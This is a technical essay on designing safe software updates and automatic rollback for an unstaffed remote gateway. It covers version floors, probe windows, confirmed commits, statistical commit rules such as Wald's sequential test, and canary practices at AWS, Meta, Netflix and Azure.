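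That works well in a workshop, but less well at a remote site. If the gateway's factory copy decays after five years in the field, refusing to run a healthy version 41 would turn a hidden fault into an outage. Until the gateway is installed on site, it should refuse to start with a bad baseline. After that, it should keep checking the baseline and report any damage to the server, but continue running. Validation also has limits, because an intact baseline can still be too old to connect to the current server.

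### Good for which data and surroundings

The known-good record for version 41 shows that it worked with a particular configuration, bootloader and set of data on the device. If any of these has changed since, the record is weaker evidence that version 41 will work now.

For its Last Known Good option, Windows saved the control set and little else. Choosing the option left user profiles, file permissions and driver files unchanged, so the restored settings could run in a combination with them that nobody had tried.

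According to Kubernetes, the kubelet validated its assigned configuration together with its command-line options and the optional features that were switched on. The same configuration could therefore pass validation on one machine and fail on another, or later fail on the same machine because an administrator had changed an option.

The 2017 design addressed one such dependency, the version of the kubelet program, by proposing to keep startup times and the list of bad configurations in a directory named after that version. Without this separation, a new kubelet that crashed because of its own bug could record so many startups that the old kubelet, once restored, would reject a configuration it had been running without trouble. The drawback is that each new kubelet has to detect bad configurations again, possibly by crashing. The designers expected both situations to be rare and accepted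 this drawback, partly because separate directories made the file format easier to change.

A rollback can also fail because of something added for the new version. KEP-3983 notes that an older kubelet doesn't recognize the command-line option that turns on the new settings directory. If an administrator adds the option and later returns to the older version without removing it, the kubelet may fail to start, even though the same program worked before.

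The gateway could fail in the same way. Version 42 might convert the stored readings to a format that 41 can't read, or the certificate that 41 uses to identify itself might have expired. The last-known-good record should therefore include, along with the version number, a hash of the configuration, the data format number, the bootloader version and the date of the last passed probe. When the supervisor reverts, it can compare these with the current values and report any difference. It should also run the probes on 41 after the revert, because 41 may no longer pass them even if it did six months ago.

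### When to raise the version floor

Raising the version floor can also make a last-known-good record false. If version 42 raises the floor to 42, the bootloader will reject version 41, even though 41 is intact and worked before the update.

For this reason, the gateway must not raise the floor while 42 is on trial. If it raised the floor as soon as it installed 42, and 42 then crashed at every start, the gateway would have two complete versions in storage but couldn't use either, because the floor would block the older one.

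In the Android Open Source Project's code for Pixel phones (2023), the function that marks a start successful saves the slot's "successful" label before it tries to raise the floor, the oldest version the phone will accept. If it can't save the label, it returns an error and leaves the floor alone. This is the safe order because some of Google's chips keep the floor in write-once memory, so nobody can lower it again.

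If raising the floor fails, the function logs the failure and still reports success, because the bootloader will try again at the next restart. A power cut between committing the version and raising the floor should be just as harmless, since it would leave the floor too low for a while. If the phone raised the floor first, a power cut could leave it with a raised floor and a version that had not yet passed.

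This order protects the phone only during the trial. If the gateway commits 42 and raises the floor, and 42 then turns out to drop the network link once a day, the gateway can't go back to 41 because 41 is now below the floor.

The gateway could commit to version 42 first and raise its minimum allowed version a week later. The risk depends on who might attack it during that week. A remote attacker would need temporary control of the running system before installing an old version, as in the attack that Android describes, so the delay helps a remote attacker only if version 42 itself has a serious hole. But the gateway is at an unstaffed site, where somebody with a cable might be able to write an old, properly signed version straight into its storage. If version 42 fixes a hole that attackers are already using, a week may be too long.

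Before the floor rises, the gateway should have a second version that meets it. Google advises Pixel owners to install the same update again so that both slots are acceptable. The second copy helps if the first is damaged, but it contains the same bugs, so a gateway that reverted from one copy of 42 to the other would still lose its link every day. A more useful fallback is version 41 with only the security fix added. Its developers would have to give it a number that meets the floor, which is easier if they count security levels separately from versions.

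The floor also affects the baseline, which is the factory copy in the gateway's read-only memory. If that copy is version 30, the gateway can't fall back to it once the floor rises above 30, and nobody can update it. Exempting it from the floor would let an attacker start version 30 with all its known security holes. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by limiting the factory copy to the code needed to download a current version and check its signature. A smaller copy has fewer holes to exploit, so there is less need for the floor to exclude it.

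## Probe windows: what to check and for how long

The gateway tries out version 42 during a probe window, the period after activation when the supervisor runs probes and can still revert automatically. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* advises engineers to define success and failure criteria in advance and to roll back automatically on failure. For the gateway, this means choosing when to start timing the window, what to probe, and what to do if the window ends without a result.

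### When the clock starts

The kubelet's ten-minute window began when an administrator assigned a configuration, so it could expire while the machine was off. Starting the window when version 42 starts is better, but the result can still be misleading. If 42 spends its first eight minutes converting stored readings, probes during that time fail for a harmless reason, and a ten-minute window leaves only two minutes to observe normal operation.

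The gateway can avoid this by dividing the window in two. Version 42 first has a limited startup time, perhaps 20 minutes, to pass every probe once. The observation period begins as soon as it has passed them all. Kubernetes makes a similar distinction for containers, which are packaged programs. *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* (Nolan, 2022) explains that a startup check shows that a container has started, a liveness check shows that it isn't stuck beyond recovery, and a readiness check shows that it can take requests.

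Elapsed time alone is weak evidence that an update works. Brooker points out that software usually fails because it is doing work, so waiting achieves nothing if nobody is using the new version. Counting requests is more informative, but use varies with the season, and engineers have to predict which requests matter. AWS therefore sets both a minimum time and a minimum amount of work, such as 100 requests to one operation. The gateway could be required to run for six hours, collect ten readings from every sensor and complete one daily upload. It would also need a deadline, because a dead sensor would otherwise prevent the trial from ending.

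### What each probe proves

A probe can show anything from the bare existence of a process to the ability to install a later version.

| What the probe checks | How the gateway could check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The process exists | The operating system lists it as running | It has frozen |
| It answers | It replies to a local status request | The code that forwards readings has failed |
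| It completes a real task | The server acknowledges a test reading | Real sensors send data that 42 can't read |
| Its users are served | The server receives real readings at the usual rate | The updater is broken |
| It can receive the next update | It downloads a small test update and checks the signature | It can't write or start a full version |

The simplest probes miss many problems. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* explains that AWS's basic status checks for rented servers don't examine the software, operating system or file system inside. A status page that always returns "success" shows little beyond the fact that the process can respond.

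More demanding probes depend on more things outside the candidate. If the server is down, version 42 will fail the test-reading probe however good it is. The supervisor should therefore run the same probes on version 41 just before switching, and postpone the trial if 41 fails. AWS likewise checks for active alarms before each stage of its own deployments and holds the change if it finds one. Developers can override the hold when the change is meant to fix the problem. A check like this would have stopped Flatcar's demonstration machine from rejecting an update because of a web server that was already broken.

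AWS monitors error rates, delays and the results of canary tests, which continuously imitate customer requests, to find out whether customers are being served. Its deployment system can also revert when the number of requests suddenly drops to zero. This check matters because a service that receives no requests records no failed ones. Similarly, if the gateway's probe counted only failed uploads, version 42 could pass without attempting any uploads.

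Averages can also hide a fault. AWS first installs a change on "one box", which typically serves at most 10% of an area's requests. If that box failed a fifth of its requests, the overall error rate would rise by at most two percentage points, so AWS also sets alarms on the box's own figures. The gateway should count readings separately for each sensor, because a failure affecting one sensor out of fifty would barely change the total.

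Red Hat includes two checks with greenboot to test whether a device can still get its next update. One looks up the network addresses of the update servers, and the other tries to connect to them. Only the first is required, so if the second fails, greenboot logs the failure but doesn't revert. This prevents a server outage from undoing healthy updates. On the gateway, a connection that worked under 41 and fails repeatedly under 42 is stronger evidence of a fault in 42, and the supervisor should revert if other connections still work.

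Red Hat also advises starting third-party applications only after greenboot has validated an update, because a rollback after they start can lose their data. This conflicts with probing real use, which requires those applications to be running. The gateway can reduce the conflict by sending test readings first and accepting real readings only after the test readings succeed.

### When time runs out without a result

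Network engineers often change a router's settings over the connection those settings control. If a new firewall rule blocks them, they can neither see the mistake nor correct it.

Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, a standard for configuring network equipment, defines a safeguard called a confirmed commit. The name is confusing, because the change is still waiting for confirmation:

1. The operator sends the change, and the device applies it and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds by default.
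2. The operator checks the result and sends an ordinary commit to confirm it.
3. If no confirmation arrives before the timer runs out, the device restores the earlier configuration.

Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how an operator who has lost access to a device regains it once the deadline passes and the device rolls back.

The safeguard works because the confirmation has to travel over the connection that the change may have broken. A script on the router that confirmed every change locally would defeat it. On the gateway, the supervisor should keep version 42 only if the server confirms receiving readings from it. If no confirmation arrives, the supervisor should go back to 41.

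By default, the operator must confirm in the same session, and losing that session makes the device revert immediately. If the operator attaches a token to the change, they can use it to confirm from another session. A dropped connection then no longer triggers a revert, but a restart still does. Confirming from a new session is also a better test, because some firewalls let an existing connection continue while blocking new ones.

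Enns allows the confirming commit to contain further changes, which then take effect without a trial. The gateway's server should therefore confirm one exact version and change nothing else in the same message. Some devices keep a separate startup configuration, and the operator has to copy the confirmed settings into it or the device will lose them at the next restart.

A Kubernetes Deployment manages a set of identical copies of a program. An administrator can set a progress deadline for its rollouts, such as 600 seconds. Progress includes creating or removing copies and having new copies become ready. If a rollout makes no progress within the deadline, Kubernetes reports `ProgressDeadlineExceeded` and takes no other action, according to its documentation. A separate tool can read that status and roll back the update.

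Reporting without reverting is reasonable there because the old copies usually keep working. In the documentation's example, one new copy gets stuck because the new version never finishes downloading, but all three old copies continue to serve requests. A delay may also be unrelated to the new version. If a rollout stops because it has reached a resource quota, an administrator can raise the quota and let it finish.

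The deadline doesn't provide an observation period, though. Kubernetes stops applying it when the rollout completes, so a version that becomes ready and starts crashing an hour later won't trigger it. Kubernetes also doesn't check the deadline while the rollout is paused. The gateway runs only one version at a time and has nobody on site to read a status message, so it needs to revert by default.

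### The arithmetic of window length

Suppose version 42 has a fault that strikes at random, on average once every M hours. The chance that it strikes at least once during a window of W hours is

1 − exp(−W/M)

where exp is the exponential function. The formula comes from dividing the window into short pieces. If M is 2 hours, the chance of a fault in any one minute is about 1 in 120. The chance of getting through ten minutes without one is about (119/120) multiplied by itself ten times, or 92%, leaving an 8% chance of catching the fault. As the pieces get shorter, the result approaches the formula.

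| Window | Fault every 2 hours on average | Fault once a day on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 22% |
| 12 hours | 99.8% | 39% |
| 24 hours | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 72 hours | over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a probe window must be three times as long as the average time between faults to have a 95% chance of catching one. Six hours without trouble is therefore good evidence against a fault that occurs every two hours on average, but little evidence against one that drops a network link once a day. If the link dropped at exactly the same time every day, a 24-hour window would be enough.

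The table assumes that the supervisor detects every fault. Suppose the link drops every two hours on average but for only 30 seconds, and the supervisor probes it for an instant every five minutes. Each drop then has a 10% chance of coinciding with a probe. A six-hour window contains three drops on average, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. Probing every 30 seconds brings the chance back to 95%. More frequent probing also raises the question of how many failed or passed probes should decide the trial, since a single failure may mean little.

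### Many machines for a short time

If a fault strikes at random regardless of uptime, running 36 gateways for ten minutes each is as likely to reveal it as running one for six hours, since both add up to six hours of running. For the fault that occurs every two hours on average, each gateway has an exp(−1/12) chance of avoiding it in ten minutes. The chance that all 36 avoid it is exp(−1/12)^36 = exp(−3), the same as for one gateway over six hours.

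A memory leak breaks this equivalence. If version 42 leaks memory and crashes after five hours, a six-hour trial on one gateway will reveal the crash. In a ten-minute trial on 36 gateways, each gateway uses only a thirtieth of its spare memory, and none crashes. A probe that measured memory use over time might detect the leak early, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

The difference is also large when the risk merely grows with uptime. If it grows in proportion to uptime, the chance of a failure on one machine becomes 1 − exp(−(W/M)²), where M now sets the time scale. With M at 2 hours, a six-hour window on one gateway has a 99.99% chance of catching the fault, compared with 22% for ten minutes on 36 gateways.

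A large group helps reveal faults that depend on local conditions, such as an unusual modem at one site. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* reports that some faults affect each group of machines so slightly that they are hard to detect from one group's data, and that others take several days to appear. An owner with many gateways should therefore watch a varied group and leave at least a few of them on trial for days.

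### How long Amazon waits

AWS has published the waiting times for its own software. It installs a change in "waves" of Regions (separate geographic areas) and starts each wave with the one-box stage. It usually waits at least one hour after a one-box stage, 12 hours after the first wave, and two to four hours after each later wave. A change normally takes four or five business days to reach every Region.

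AWS calls these waits "bake time". Some damage builds slowly, especially when a service isn't busy, and without a wait it could reach several Regions before anyone noticed it in the first. Earlier waves wait longer because AWS has less evidence about the change at that stage. The default times are cautious because no developer is watching most deployments.

The first wave goes to a Region with few requests, which limits the harm but makes evidence accumulate slowly. The second goes to a busy Region, where customers are likely to use all the new code. By the formula, one hour on one machine gives only a 39% chance of catching the two-hour fault, so the one-box stage mainly screens out faults that appear quickly. Twelve hours on one machine would raise that chance to 99.8%.

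AWS also avoids starting deployments at night, on weekends and on office holidays, when engineers take longer to respond, and many teams exclude Fridays and late afternoons too. If the permitted hours are too short, changes pile up and go out together, which increases the chance that one of them is bad. The gateway's owner could use the same schedule, so that a technician is available if both 42 and the automatic recovery fail.

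A single gateway has no later waves, so its one window has to provide all the evidence.

### What a long window costs

For a large service, every hour between stages delays the new version on the remaining machines. If the change fixes a security hole, attackers have longer to exploit it on those machines. AWS can shorten the waits for an urgent fix, but the change still passes through every stage. To partly make up for the shorter waits, very experienced engineers review the change, developers watch it actively, and the team limits other changes at the same time.

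A long window does less harm on the gateway, because version 42 runs during its trial and its security fixes are already in effect. It does delay raising the version floor, which gives an attacker who can install old software longer to do so. It also delays the next update.

Suppose version 43 arrives while 42 is on trial. Writing 43 into the unused slot would overwrite 41, the only version that has passed its trial. The supervisor can delay 43 or, if 43 is urgent, return to 41 and write 43 over 42. The second option keeps a proven fallback, but it means running 41 during the download, with any security hole that 42 fixed.

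Network engineers met a similar problem with confirmed commits. In IETF's *Confirmed commit* (2013), a mailing-list discussion, Bierman gives an example in which one change creates a setting with the value 20, and a second changes it to 30 before anyone confirms the first. If the confirmation timer then runs out, going back one step would restore 20, which nobody had confirmed. A proposed correction to the standard, IETF's *Errata Held for Document Update, RFC6241 (3821)*, would instead restore the configuration from before the whole sequence.

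Each new confirmed commit also restarts the timer. If the gateway worked this way with a six-hour window and updates arrived every four hours, no version would ever pass. Making ordinary updates wait for the current trial to finish avoids this problem.

Overlapping changes also make faults harder to attribute. If a serious alarm goes off at AWS, every deployment the team has in progress in that Region rolls back, including those that did not cause the problem. With longer windows, more changes are in progress at once and could be rolled back this way.

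Longer windows also leave more time for an unrelated problem to make a trial fail. If the mobile network has a long outage once every 30 days on average, and any such outage makes the gateway revert, the chance of rejecting a good version for this reason is 0.8% with a six-hour window and 9.5% with a 72-hour window.

No practical window catches every fault. Brooker cites a long outage at the games company Roblox, caused by a design flaw that had long gone unnoticed. For the gateway, 72 hours is a reasonable choice when no urgent update is waiting, because it gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once a day on average. This assumes the supervisor can recognize failures that version 42 did not cause.

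### When the prober is at fault

A probe can fail because the program running it is slow. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) studied this problem in *Lifeguard* for SWIM, a method that groups of computers use to detect failed members. Each computer regularly sends a message to another and waits for a reply. If none arrives in time, it asks several others to try. If they also get no answer, it reports a suspected failure to the group, and the suspected computer has a limited time to reply that it is working.

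An overloaded computer can wrongly report that a healthy one has failed because it doesn't process the healthy computer's reply in time. To reproduce the problem, Dadgar and colleagues overloaded some computers in a group of 100 for five minutes. With ordinary SWIM, a single overloaded computer caused false alarms about healthy ones. When four were overloaded, even healthy computers raised hundreds of false alarms about each other.

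In Lifeguard, a modification of SWIM, each computer keeps a score from 0 to 8 to track whether it might be the slow one. It adds a point when a probe fails or when it has to refute a report that it may have failed, and subtracts a point when a probe succeeds. When it asks other computers to try a probe, they are supposed to tell it if they get no answer. If that message doesn't arrive, it adds another point. The computer multiplies its normal time limit by its score plus one, so a limit of half a second can grow to 4.5 seconds.

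Lifeguard also gives a suspected computer more time at first and shortens that time as other computers independently report the same suspicion. In a third change, any computer that probes a suspected one also tells it about the suspicion, so that it can answer sooner.

To measure the effect, Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 copies of their software and repeatedly paused message handling in some of them. Across all experiments, Lifeguard reduced false alarms from 339,002 to 5,193, a fall of more than 98%. False alarms raised by healthy copies fell from 1,326 to 25. The median time to detect a real failure barely changed, from 12.44 to 12.45 seconds. The slowest detections took longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds.

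The gateway can't copy this design completely, because its supervisor has no other computers to consult and shares a processor with the candidate, version 42. If 42 uses all the processor time, it slows the supervisor, and extending the time limits would mean ignoring the fault. The supervisor should record how quickly it runs simple tasks under version 41 and compare that with its speed under 42. It can allow extra time for an occasional delay, but it should count persistent slowness against 42 and never extend the final deadline.

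A fast prober can also do damage if its health checks are wrong. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage in which AWS put new health-checking machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. These machines reported healthy equipment alternately as failed and working. The changing results overloaded the checking system, and automatic failover removed working capacity. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and stopped it at 9:36 a.m. by disabling automatic failover. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads requests across machines, can remove through automatic failover.

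Nolan recommends a quick way to disable health checks in such emergencies. Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, automatically ignores the health results and sends requests to all servers if the share of healthy ones falls below a threshold.

An owner with many gateways could use a similar rule, but a bad update can also make many machines fail at once, so the server should compare gateways running 42 with those still running 41. If both groups fail the same probe, the server should send a command to pause the trials to every gateway it can reach. A gateway that has lost contact won't receive the command, so it should return to 41 at its deadline.

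## How many passes are enough

Besides probes and a window, the supervisor needs a commit rule for deciding, from the sequence of passes and failures, whether to keep version 42 or return to 41. A commit rule is a statistical test, and for simple rules an engineer can calculate in advance the chance of keeping a bad version and the chance of undoing a good one.

Let p be the chance that a version passes any one probe, and assume for now that the probes are independent. In the examples below, a healthy version passes 99% of its probes, because even a good gateway sometimes loses a message. A weak version passes 90% and a broken one passes 50%.

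### Passes in a row

Suppose the supervisor commits after k passes in a row and starts counting again after any failure. Let E(k) be the average number of probes this takes. To reach k passes in a row, the candidate must first reach k − 1 and then take one more probe. If that probe fails, which has a chance of 1 − p, the count returns to zero. Therefore

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k)

which rearranges to E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/p. For a broken version with p = 0.5, the averages for one to five passes are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. The general solution is

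E(k) = (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) × p^k)

With a threshold of five, a healthy version needs 5.2 probes on average, a weak one 6.9 and a broken one 62.

Requiring five passes in a row only delays a broken version that passes half its probes, even though that version needs 62 probes on average to meet the rule and a healthy one needs 5.2. The broken version's chance of passing the first five probes is 0.5^5, or 3%. But if the supervisor keeps probing and restarts the count after each failure, the chance of five passes in a row somewhere in 60 probes is about 62%. With one probe a minute for six hours, it is 99.8%.

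Raising the threshold to ten reduces these chances to 2.5% in 60 probes and 16% in six hours, and a healthy version then needs 10.6 probes on average. The chance still grows with time, so a longer window makes this rule more lenient.

### Counting failures as well

The opposite rule is to revert after any failed probe. A healthy version that passes each probe 99% of the time has a 0.99^30, or 74%, chance of passing all 30, so the supervisor would undo a good update 26% of the time. With one probe a minute for six hours, it would undo a good update 97% of the time.

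Most practical rules fall between these extremes. The supervisor can set separate thresholds, such as committing after five consecutive passes and reverting after three consecutive failures. It can also require k passes out of n probes or cap the total number of failures. The table gives the chance that each rule commits a version.

| Rule for committing | Healthy (99%) | Weak (90%) | Broken (50%) |
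|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passes in a row at any point in 60 probes | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 62% |
| No failures in 30 probes | 74% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 5 passes in a row before 3 failures in a row | over 99.9% | 99% | 18% |
| At least 28 passes in 30 probes | 99.7% | 41% | under 0.1% |
| 5 passes in a row before the third failure in total | over 99.9% | 93% | 9% |
| 30 passes in a row before the third failure in total | 98% | 12% | under 0.1% |

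For separate thresholds of k passes and m failures in a row, with q = 1 − p, the chance of committing is

p^(k−1) × (1 − q^m) / (p^(k−1) + q^(m−1) − p^(k−1) × q^(m−1))

The probability that an update meets a k-of-n rule is the sum of the binomial probabilities of k, k + 1 and so on up to n passes. Requiring 28 passes in 30 probes allows two failures, so the supervisor can revert at the third without running the remaining probes.

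The formula for a cap on total failures is simpler. If the third failure ends the trial, the candidate has three attempts to pass k probes in a row, each with a p^k chance of success, so its chance of committing is 1 − (1 − p^k)^3. Because failures never drop out of the total, a broken version can't keep retrying until it passes k in a row by chance.

The weak version is hard to catch. Every rule with a threshold of five commits it more than 90% of the time, because five probes are too few to reliably detect a fault that affects one probe in ten. Requiring 30 passes in a row before the third failure commits most healthy versions and rejects most weak ones. This rule takes about 35 probes on average for a healthy version and never more than 90.

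### What a clean record proves

If a version fails a fraction f of its probes, its chance of passing n independent probes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n probes with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The earlier rule of thumb that a window should last three times the average time between faults comes from the same logarithm.

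If n independent probes all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 passes and 1% after 300. The approximation is poor for very small n. The exact limit after five passes is 45%, so five passes can't rule out a version that fails two probes in five.

The candidate's failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A version that fails one probe in a thousand still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 probes. If the supervisor allows one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so proving a failure rate below 1% takes about 470 probes.

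### Probes that fail together

These figures all assume that probes are independent, which is rarely true on a gateway. Suppose version 42 has an intermittent network fault, with good and bad spells that each last an hour on average. Over a week it would fail half its probes, like the broken version above. But if the supervisor takes five probes one minute apart, it has a 50% chance of starting in a good spell, and that spell has a 94% chance of lasting four more minutes. Version 42 therefore passes all five probes about 47% of the time, compared with 3% if the probes were independent.

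When each result resembles the one before it, with a correlation of r, the amount of evidence in a long series of n probes is roughly that of

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. In this example r is 0.967, so 360 probes over six hours are worth about six. Probing once an hour would give only six results, but they would be worth nearly five independent ones. Frequent probes are still useful for catching brief faults, as long as the supervisor doesn't treat each pass as fresh evidence.

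Failures also cluster, so a rule that reverts at the third failure can undo a good version because of one event, such as a three-minute drop in the mobile network. The supervisor can count all failures within, say, ten minutes as one. If several probes that use the same server fail at the same moment, those failures should also count as one.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Running a fixed number of probes wastes time when the answer is clear early. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which determines after every result whether to stop. The engineer chooses two failure rates to tell apart and an acceptable chance of mistaking each for the other.

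Suppose the gateway has to distinguish the healthy version from the weak one, with a target of 5% for each mistake. A pass is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely from the healthy version, and a failure is 0.10/0.01 = 10 times as likely from the weak one. The test multiplies these ratios together and stops when the result favors one version by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and rounding gives a rule that the supervisor can keep as a single number:

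1. Start the score at 0.
2. Subtract 1 for each pass and add 24 for each failure.
3. Commit at −31 and revert at +31.

A candidate that never fails is committed after 31 probes. One failure raises the number of passes it needs by 24, and a second ends the trial unless the candidate has passed at least 18 probes by then. This rule commits a healthy version 98% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time. It takes an average of 39 probes for the healthy version and 24 for the weak one. A fixed-length test with nearly the same error rates takes 61 probes and allows two failures.

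Wald's test still depends on independent probe results and on the two chosen failure rates. If a version fails 4% of its probes, which is between those rates, the score drifts in neither direction and the trial can run for a long time. The gateway's deadline therefore still applies.

### Running both versions at once

A fixed standard such as "99% of probes pass" can be wrong when the network is slow. An owner with many machines can instead compare the new version with the old one running at the same time. Engineers call the group with the new version a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes trying each change on a small share of the traffic before expanding it. Google's own canary system compares the new version with a control group and doesn't try to establish "absolute health".

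*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this method across thousands of Meta's services. Each health check compares machines that have received a change with matching machines that haven't. Daily and weekly cycles and traffic spikes affect both groups, so they largely cancel out. A check can tolerate a certain fraction of bad data points, which makes it a k-of-n rule. It can also skip groups too small to give a clear result.

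When the new version gets only a small share of traffic, a rise in failures can take a long time to detect. AWS's *Amazon ECS supports built in linear and canary deployments* gives 5–10% as a typical canary share. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests an hour, normally fails 1% of them, and sends 5% to the new version. The canary needs about 1,600 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. At 50 requests an hour, that takes about 32 hours.

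Meta's main problem was false alarms, which KL and colleagues attribute to overly strict thresholds, small groups and unreliable dependencies. As at Azure, engineers began to ignore the alarms. Meta then began tracking how well each check performed, including whether engineers retried the same change after a rollback. It also let owners test a proposed check against 30 days of past data before using it.

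Over a year, the false positive rate across Meta fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was 0.5% too low. KL and colleagues don't report how many faults the checks missed, so some of the improvement may have come from making checks less sensitive, although the replay tool let owners see that risk before they loosened a check. Most owners never changed the default check, and improving it did more overall than helping individual owners write better ones.

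A single gateway can't run both versions at once, but it can use the replay tool's method. Its supervisor can store version 41's probe results for a month, then calculate how often a proposed rule would have rejected that version. Version 41 is known to work, so a rule that would have rolled it back is too strict.

### Looking at the results early

Engineers watching a canary want to stop a bad release immediately, so they check the comparison repeatedly. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look. Each extra look gives a test with a 5% false alarm rate another chance to raise a false alarm, so the overall rate rises above 5%.

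Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) of Netflix, in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, used simulated data to measure how often repeated testing raises false alarms. They drew values for both software versions from the same distribution, so any alarm was false, and tested after each new pair of values, up to 5,000 pairs. Of 100 simulations, two standard tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 respectively, while the paper's own sequential test raised none.

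A sequential test sets a wider margin of error, chosen so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5% however many times someone looks at the data. One simple way is to give each successive look a smaller share of the 5%, with the shares set so that their total stays below 5% however many looks there are. Lindon and colleagues use a tighter version that, unlike Wald's test, doesn't require choosing two failure rates in advance.

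Netflix also compares whole distributions instead of averages when it measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making the longest delays much worse, and customers with slow connections would notice.

In one real canary, the test detected an increase in this delay after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing videos, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier single-look tests would have taken 30 minutes or more.

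These speeds depend on Netflix's traffic and on the size of the faults. Showing that a version is good takes far longer than showing that it's bad. Suppose engineers want 95% confidence that the two distributions are within five percentage points of each other everywhere. By the formulas in the paper, they need about 14,000 measurements of each version if they check only once, and can need about 52,000 if they check continuously. At one measurement a minute, a gateway would take 36 days to collect 52,000.

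Later work has tried to reduce this disadvantage. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens canary tests by adjusting for other information about the devices. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that many existing sequential tests are less sensitive than they could be at the same false alarm rate. It proposes repeatedly predicting what an ordinary test will conclude once all the data have arrived.

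Changing conditions are a separate difficulty. When Lindon and colleagues count events such as errors, they assume that the pattern of gaps between events stays the same throughout the test, which is reasonable for a test lasting a minute but less so for one lasting a day. Lindon and Malek provide tests for event counts that remain valid when rates vary over time.

Memory leaks cause crashes only after hours of running. This violates another common assumption, that the new version's failure rate is a constant multiple of the old version's. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops a test that does not need this assumption and applies the test to a real canary that split devices equally between the two versions.

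### Finding the update responsible

When several updates overlap, Gandalf, Azure's monitoring system, also has to select which one to stop. Azure carries out more than 300 deployments a day.

Gandalf first predicts the normal number of each kind of fault from the past 30 days and flags counts more than four standard deviations from the prediction. Each fault then votes against every update that its machine received beforehand and vetoes every update that came afterward. If P is the number of votes against an update and B the number of vetoes, the score is

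log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Using natural logarithms, the score is 3.7 with 40 votes and no vetoes, but ten vetoes lower it to 1.0 because the fault was already occurring before the update. Gandalf calculates the score for faults within one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the update, and weights the four scores 8, 4, 2 and 1.

It also discards a match unless at least 80% of the machines with the fault fit the update's deployment. It assigns less blame to older updates. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases determines whether the damage is widespread enough to stop the deployment.

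A fast version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each update and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower version covers 30 days and takes about three hours. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appear within the first hour.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on Azure's host machines. Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of its alarms were correct (precision) and that its recall was 100%. They define 100% recall as no high-impact outages from bad updates, a weaker claim than catching every fault. For Azure's management services, precision and recall were both about 95%, based on the counts given earlier.

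Removing the vetoes lowered precision by 8.7%. Precision fell by 58.8% when old blame no longer faded, because Gandalf kept attributing failures to an update whose bug engineers had already fixed. Changing the window lengths made little difference unless the shorter windows became too long.

More sensitive detection doesn't avoid the trade-off between missed problems and false alarms. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, compared 25 methods for finding slowdowns against the test Mozilla uses now. Many found more real slowdowns but raised many more false alarms. Letting several methods vote improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 11%.

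### The defaults in Kubernetes and Amazon ECS

Most engineers start with thresholds from an existing system. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, Kubernetes by default probes a container every ten seconds and allows one second for an answer. It counts the container as healthy after one pass and unhealthy after three failures in a row. Developers can raise the pass threshold for readiness probes, but it is fixed at one for startup and liveness probes.

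The earlier formula also gives the average time to three failures in a row if p is the chance that a probe fails. A container that fails 1% of its probes independently will take about a million probes, or 117 days, to fail three in a row. One that fails 10% will take about three hours. The default therefore tolerates occasional failures well, and it still detects a dead container within about half a minute.

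Requiring only one pass makes sense for readiness because Kubernetes can stop sending requests if the container fails later. It would be a poor rule for committing an update, since a broken version that passes half its probes would need only two probes on average to be committed. Readiness and liveness probes also don't determine which version runs. Kubernetes restarts the same container after a failed liveness probe and stops sending it traffic after a failed readiness probe.

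Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* gives a slow-starting program a separate limit of 30 failures at ten-second intervals, or five minutes. If a check can't run properly, Kubernetes records a third result, "unknown", takes no action and tries again. The gateway should do the same, but it shouldn't pass a candidate whose probe results are still unknown at the deadline.

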